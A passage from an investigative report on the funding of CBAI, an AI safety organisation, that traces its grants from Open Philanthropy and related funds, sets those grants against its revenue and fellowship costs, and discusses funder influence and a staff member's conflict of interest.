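| Good Ventures Foundation | $151,678 | $151,678 | None |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $975,986 | The six others made by 2024 | $838 |

The community foundation gave $1,849,420 for 2024, exactly the sum of three grants Open Philanthropy had announced. An independent donor would be very unlikely to give that amount.

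The foundation probably paid the money from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends grants. The charity legally makes the gift, so its name appears on the tax return rather than the donor's. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the grants Open Philanthropy recommends are most commonly paid by donor-advised funds, Good Ventures and the Action Fund. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff for its research.

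The totals for the Action Fund may be close by chance. Only one of its six payments, $38,220 for a workshop, equals an announced grant. Its only payment in 2024 was $180,000 for a cybersecurity bootcamp, more than four times the amount announced for one, and it recorded nothing that year for an organisers' workshop. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* provides better evidence of the connection. It lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, among the fund's officers and directors for 2024.

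### CBAI's income and spending

The three payers' gifts account for essentially all of CBAI's revenue in those two years, going by the figures in Grantable's profile of CBAI.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts the three payers recorded | $1,345,986 | $2,181,098 |
| CBAI's revenue | $1,497,763 | $1,968,408 |
| CBAI's spending | $1,128,480 | $1,106,851 |
| CBAI's total assets | $374,343 | $1,361,474 |

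CBAI's 2023 income was $151,777 more than the grants Good Ventures recorded for that year. The Harvard office grant of $151,678 probably explains almost all of the difference. Good Ventures recorded it in 2024, but Open Philanthropy seems to have awarded it in 2023, and CBAI probably counted it then. If so, CBAI had $99 of other income that year.

Over the two years combined, the payers still recorded $60,913 more than CBAI reported in revenue. CBAI may have returned some unspent money or counted part of a gift in a different year. Either way, CBAI is unlikely to have had another large donor before 2025.

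CBAI's assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about 15 months of spending at that year's rate, but it probably couldn't spend them freely. Open Philanthropy had awarded the $1,170,000 for AISST and MAIA that October, an amount equal to 86% of the assets. If CBAI had received all of it and spent little by December, most of its assets were already committed to the student groups.

### What the fellowship grant paid for

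Good Ventures records the $350,000 grant as support for CBAI's summer research fellowship. That is about $23,300 for each of the 15 places in the first cohort. The stipend was $8,000, and the maximum rent allowance for two months was $5,000. That leaves about $10,300 per place, or $155,000 in total, for meals, computing, workshops, office space and the research managers' pay.

About half the cohort also received funding to stay longer. If seven fellows stayed two more months on the same terms, their stipends and rent would have come to $91,000, well over half of what was left. CBAI may have needed other money for the fellowship or spent less than the maximum on housing.

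The $23,300 is the cost per place, so the cost per fellow would be higher if some places were empty, reaching $35,000 if only ten people came. The figure also leaves out most of the cost of the mentors' time if their universities and companies were paying their salaries. A programme that had to hire its mentors would cost much more.

CBAI's plans for 2026 needed more money than this. Stipends for 15 spring places and 30 summer places would come to $420,000, not counting rooms or meals, and CBAI also planned to pay a much larger team. The latest known grant is from May 2025, so CBAI must have been relying on savings or on money that isn't public. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source, given its record, but another foundation or a company may have joined it. Crowdfunding probably hasn't contributed much, since CBAI's Manifund profile shows a balance of zero and no pending offers.

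### How a funder shapes an organisation

A charity that accepts a grant for a particular purpose normally must spend it on that purpose unless the donor agrees to a change. Most of CBAI's grants were tied in this way to one group or programme. The five grants specifically for the Harvard and MIT groups come to about $2.6 million, or 65% of the total. Funding for the fellowship, now CBAI's main programme, makes up 9%.

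The closest thing to general support for CBAI is the $387,741 that Open Philanthropy gave for outreach and education in AI safety, and even that included help for the student groups. If CBAI's board had wanted to spend less on the groups and use the money to double the first fellowship, it would have had to ask the funder to change the terms attached to the $1,170,000 or make a new grant.

CBAI or the students may have proposed all of the programmes, so Open Philanthropy didn't necessarily design any of them. For example, student members of AISST organised the three-day conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, though the grant went to CBAI. In such a case, the funder's main power is to refuse a grant.

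A funder can also decline to renew a grant. Office leases and salaries continue after a grant runs out, so an organisation that has hired people needs another grant to keep them. Open Philanthropy funded organisers' workshops three times, with the amount rising from $38,220 to $78,000. It probably liked the results, and the repeated funding also gave CBAI a reason to keep offering similar workshops.

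The prospect of another grant can affect what people do even if neither side mentions it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that when it suggests an activity, a grantee will occasionally respond with a major proposal to do it, even if the grantee has good reasons to think it's a bad idea. It also said that it gets little criticism by default because people fear losing their funding. It told its staff to make clear when they are only sharing a passing thought, to be honest about the chances of renewal, and to use anonymous surveys.

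These measures may help, but CBAI is in an especially weak position to disagree. The Action Fund alone spent $58.6 million in 2024, of which about 0.3% went to CBAI. Open Philanthropy could have dropped CBAI without much effect on its own work, while CBAI would have lost nearly all its income. An anonymous survey is also less reassuring to an organisation whose circumstances are easy to recognise.

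### The argument over funding student groups

There is a good case for funding student groups. Students are still choosing careers, and a volunteer who is also taking four courses has little time to find an office or keep accounts. Open Philanthropy's grants gave the organisers at Harvard and MIT space and administrative help. The money could be well spent if even a few members went on to do important safety research they wouldn't have done otherwise.

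The objection is that one donor's views may define the subject on campus. Students interested in extreme risks from AI can join a group with an office, free meals and mentors, while those who care more about issues such as surveillance or discrimination may find a club with none of these. They could reasonably conclude that extreme risks are the more serious topic. The funding can also affect which questions the organisers ask, since they know what kind of group has received money before.

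A reader of Open Philanthropy's post made a similar complaint about animal charities. The reader argued that groups close to effective altruism tend to get funding and others don't, and that this leads to more conformity and less criticism. Another reader suggested giving prizes to grantees who changed the funder's mind about something important. Open Philanthropy replied that such prizes could take a lot of work to get right, and that it was often looking for smaller comments about how its processes affected grantees.

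That reply doesn't address the complaint about conformity. A funder can take criticism well from the groups it supports and still hear nothing from people who never applied. The best remedy for AISST and MAIA would probably be a second funder with different priorities, or more money from their universities. Either would also make it easier for the students to turn down a grant whose terms they disliked.

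### Levin's two roles

Levin, who co-founded CBAI and was its secretary in 2024, works for its main funder, Coefficient Giving. He joined in June 2023, and the funder lists him as a program officer in AI governance and policy, working on grants and strategy for US AI policy. His forum profile, tlevin, gives the more junior title of associate program officer. The profile uses the name the funder adopted in late 2025, so he was probably promoted after that.

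A different team from Levin's handled the CBAI grants. The announcements from October 2024 onwards list them under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which tries to increase the number of people working on such risks. Earlier announcements, such as those for the bootcamp grants, describe the same aim in other words. Levin worked on policy, which Luke Muehlhauser ran until Coefficient Giving put someone new in charge of its US AI policy work in 2026. Nothing published shows that Levin took part in any decision about CBAI.

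Open Philanthropy made its first grants to CBAI about five months before he arrived, so his job can't explain how the funding began. But at least $2.46 million of the $4.02 million came afterwards. The largest grant came in 2024, when he was both an Open Philanthropy employee and an officer of CBAI.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships that could affect their judgement, including close friends and former employers, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do, which may include having the investigator tell the people approving the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the case. If Levin had investigated a grant to CBAI, he would have had to declare his connection.

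In the same policy, Coefficient Giving says it will "generally discourage board service, especially on the boards of grantees or potential grantees". It allows board service under certain conditions, but suggests that staff consider attending meetings as observers or giving detailed feedback instead. If Levin's post as CBAI's secretary in 2024 came with a board seat, it was an exception to what his employer now prefers. The policy changes from time to time, and he may have taken the post under an earlier version.

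Outsiders can't check which safeguards the funder used. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. We can therefore infer very little from the absence of Levin's name in the grant announcements. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, a forum post, called for more openness and noted that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations publish their policies. It also reported an unsuccessful search for Open Philanthropy's full policy. Coefficient Giving now publishes a summary but keeps the full policy internal.

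Levin's position could cause problems at CBAI even if he has nothing to do with its grants. He could leave the room when the board discusses an application to Coefficient Giving, as Marks could for a decision about Anthropic. The problem is harder to avoid in ordinary meetings, where staff who think Coefficient Giving is pushing CBAI in the wrong direction would have to say so in front of one of the funder's employees. Staff who have worked with him for years may trust him completely, but a new research manager might be more careful.
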